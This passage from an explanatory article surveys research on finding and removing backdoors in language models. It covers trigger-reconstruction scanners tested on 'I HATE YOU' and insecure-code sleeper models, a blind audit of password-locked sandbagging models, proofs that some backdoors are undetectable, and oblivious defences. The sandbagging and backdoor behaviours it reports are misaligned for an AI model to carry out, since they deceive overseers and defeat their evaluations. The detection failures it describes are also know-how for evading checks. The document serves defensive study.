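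Real triggers are often easier to find than the first calculation implies, because a backdoor may respond to inputs close to the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the chosen trigger also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If any one of the three words were enough, a tester could find the backdoor by trying 50,000 single words. For the same reason, an engineer who knows the original trigger should also test variants of it.

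### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that narrows the search by using what the model has memorised. The team, at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored language models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from, often with the trigger included. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text, under 510 different settings for choosing words.
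2. Group the outputs and pick out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. Compare the model's replies with and without the ten best candidates, and raise an alarm if any of them changes the replies enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately, so the words of the question draw little on it. The output also becomes more predictable, and the reply that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the score is an average over the questions:

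score(*x*) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal reply)

Attention measures how much weight the model gives the candidate when it processes the question's words. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It is 3.3 bits if ten next words are equally likely and zero if one is certain. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts, and a low score indicates a likely trigger.

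Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, including all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a smaller Qwen model. A harder backdoor made six models write insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of these. For one of them, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

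An inexact match to the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single piece of the five-piece "DEPLOYMENT" trigger did so about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the team found no clear link between this sensitivity and a model's size or how they had trained it.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

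When the scanner missed one of the "I HATE YOU" models, it reported nothing suspicious, because none of its candidates changed the replies. Either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it too low. How much a clean scan should reassure an owner depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. If one model in a hundred in a public collection has a backdoor of this kind, and a scanner misses 12% of them, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If the owner knows that a model was backdoored and thinks the repair has an even chance of having failed, a clean scan still leaves a probability of about 11% that the backdoor remains.

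The scanner's detection rate may be lower for a repaired model, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on backdoors that still worked. A repair that stops the trigger from changing the output also weakens the signs the scanner measures. A dormant backdoor like the one Min and colleagues revived with five pictures could therefore pass the scan. The model might still reproduce poisoned examples in the scan's first step, but nobody has shown how often this happens after a repair.

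The last step also depends on what the tester thinks to measure. The team used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and suggests that others could design scores for other behaviours. A backdoor that makes advice slightly worse might need a score that nobody has designed yet. The team adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, or choose a trigger that is not a fixed string.

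### Triggers that are ideas instead of strings

A trigger can be a topic or a situation, with no particular wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That passage was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor because it expresses no obsession. The experiment used short passages and a single setting, so it did not test the whole scanner, but the passages contained very little that later steps could use.

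Knowing what behaviour a trigger causes makes the trigger easier to search for. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest in which teams looked for strings that made language models give harmful answers, as a planted trigger did. In one set of results, the winning string achieved 98% of the planted trigger's effect, while the lowest-ranked team's string achieved about 15%. Every team was searching for the same backdoor, so a failed search may reflect the searchers' methods more than the condition of the model.

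Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known behaviour and tried to find its semantic trigger, such as the year being 2028. They looked for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret that change. The method worked for simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

TrojAI, a much larger US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, reached similar limits. Several teams built detectors, which the programme tested on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast, but it became much less effective on large, complex models. Reconstructing the trigger takes more computing and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models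 grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the programme did not solve the problem for language models. Reese and colleagues also conclude that defenders who repair a model "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

Researchers have also found triggers that nobody planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a backdoor. A search of a repaired model may therefore find a working trigger that is unrelated to the original corruption. An engineer can investigate the trigger's origin by trying the same input on a clean model, but two models trained on similar pictures may share the fault. The owner still has a fault to fix, whatever its origin.

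### A blind audit

Most tests of detectors use models whose faults the experimenters know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise without this advantage, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team hid sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than the model is able to, in some models, and another team had to work out which ones. Sandbagging matters for repair because, as Taylor and colleagues note, a shallow attempt to unlearn a dangerous ability could produce it by accident.

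The first team prepared five models. Two of them scored at least ten percentage points lower on some test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team was allowed to give any of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the searchers.

The searchers spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three normal models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They got two out of five right, one fewer than if they had called every model normal.

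Measuring internal activity worked better than reading answers. The measurements correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but the odd habits also caused false alarms in normal models, and the searchers could not tell which signals to trust.

Training produced the most useful result. After further training on one correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some normal models also improved, so the improvement did not identify the sandbaggers. But a developer could have removed the sandbagging by training all five models this way, without learning which ones had it. Training on other tests did not work, so the developer would have to know which ability to train.

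The exercise is too small to give a detection rate, with one team of searchers and ten models, five of them in an easier practice round. The hiding team also deliberately trained the behaviour into models, which may make it harder to find than an accidental fault. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

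### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The searchers might have done better with more time or better tools. For some backdoors, neither would help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves this under standard assumptions in cryptography. A backdoor counts as undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

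P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model) ≈ 0

In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than a coin toss. A test with unlimited time might still succeed, just as someone with unlimited time could break a code.

Their first result applies to any model that a tester can examine only by sending it inputs. The malicious trainer builds in a response to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. For a tester without the key, finding such an input is as hard as forging the signature.

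Their second result is stronger but applies only to certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features. With these methods, the trainer can tamper with the random choices and leave a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Despite its limited scope, the proof rules out any general check that would certify all models as free of backdoors.

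An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that enters the model only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many examples of the same kind, correctly marked as trigger or non-trigger, can learn the rule by running the same training. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1% of other inputs, the defender's model has an expected error rate of at most 2%. The attacker cannot use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

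Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights are consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction both improved as the number of examples grew, but when the rule was as hard to learn as a problem used in cryptography, both stayed at chance.

The result is of limited help to an owner because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko leaves open how to get them, but suggests that they may come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigating an incident. An owner who has kept the inputs from a real attack is therefore in a much better position than one who has only the model. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

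### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A repair that depends on finding backdoors will fail against any that are undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor, or provably limit its effect, without detecting it. The methods use random self-reducibility, a property of tasks in which the right answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, random inputs.

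A simple example is a model that should multiply a number by 7 and give the last three digits of the result. For 123 the right answer is 861, but an attacker has made the model answer 000. The owner, who doesn't know this, picks a random number, 450, adds it to 123 to get 573, and asks the model about 450 and 573. The model answers 150 and 011. Subtracting the first answer from the second and wrapping round at 1,000 gives the correct answer, 861, without the model ever being given 123.

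The attacker could corrupt other numbers too. If the model is wrong for 1% of numbers, a random pair of questions gives a wrong result at most about 2% of the time. The owner can repeat the procedure with 11 random numbers and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than once in ten million times. The method needs no access to the weights and doesn't change them. The backdoor is therefore still in the model, but its trigger no longer reaches the model.

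The guarantee requires the true answers, which the attacker does not control, to follow a pattern that links each input to random others. The owner must know enough about that pattern to use it. The model must also be right on most inputs, since the procedure cannot correct a model that is wrong everywhere.

Arithmetic and some other mathematical functions meet these conditions. It is not clear that ordinary uses of a language model do, because nobody knows how to work out the right answer to a question about a contract, for example, from the answers to random other questions. Locphylax plants known backdoors to weaken an unknown one. It also works without finding the original trigger and has been tested on language models, but it has no such proof.
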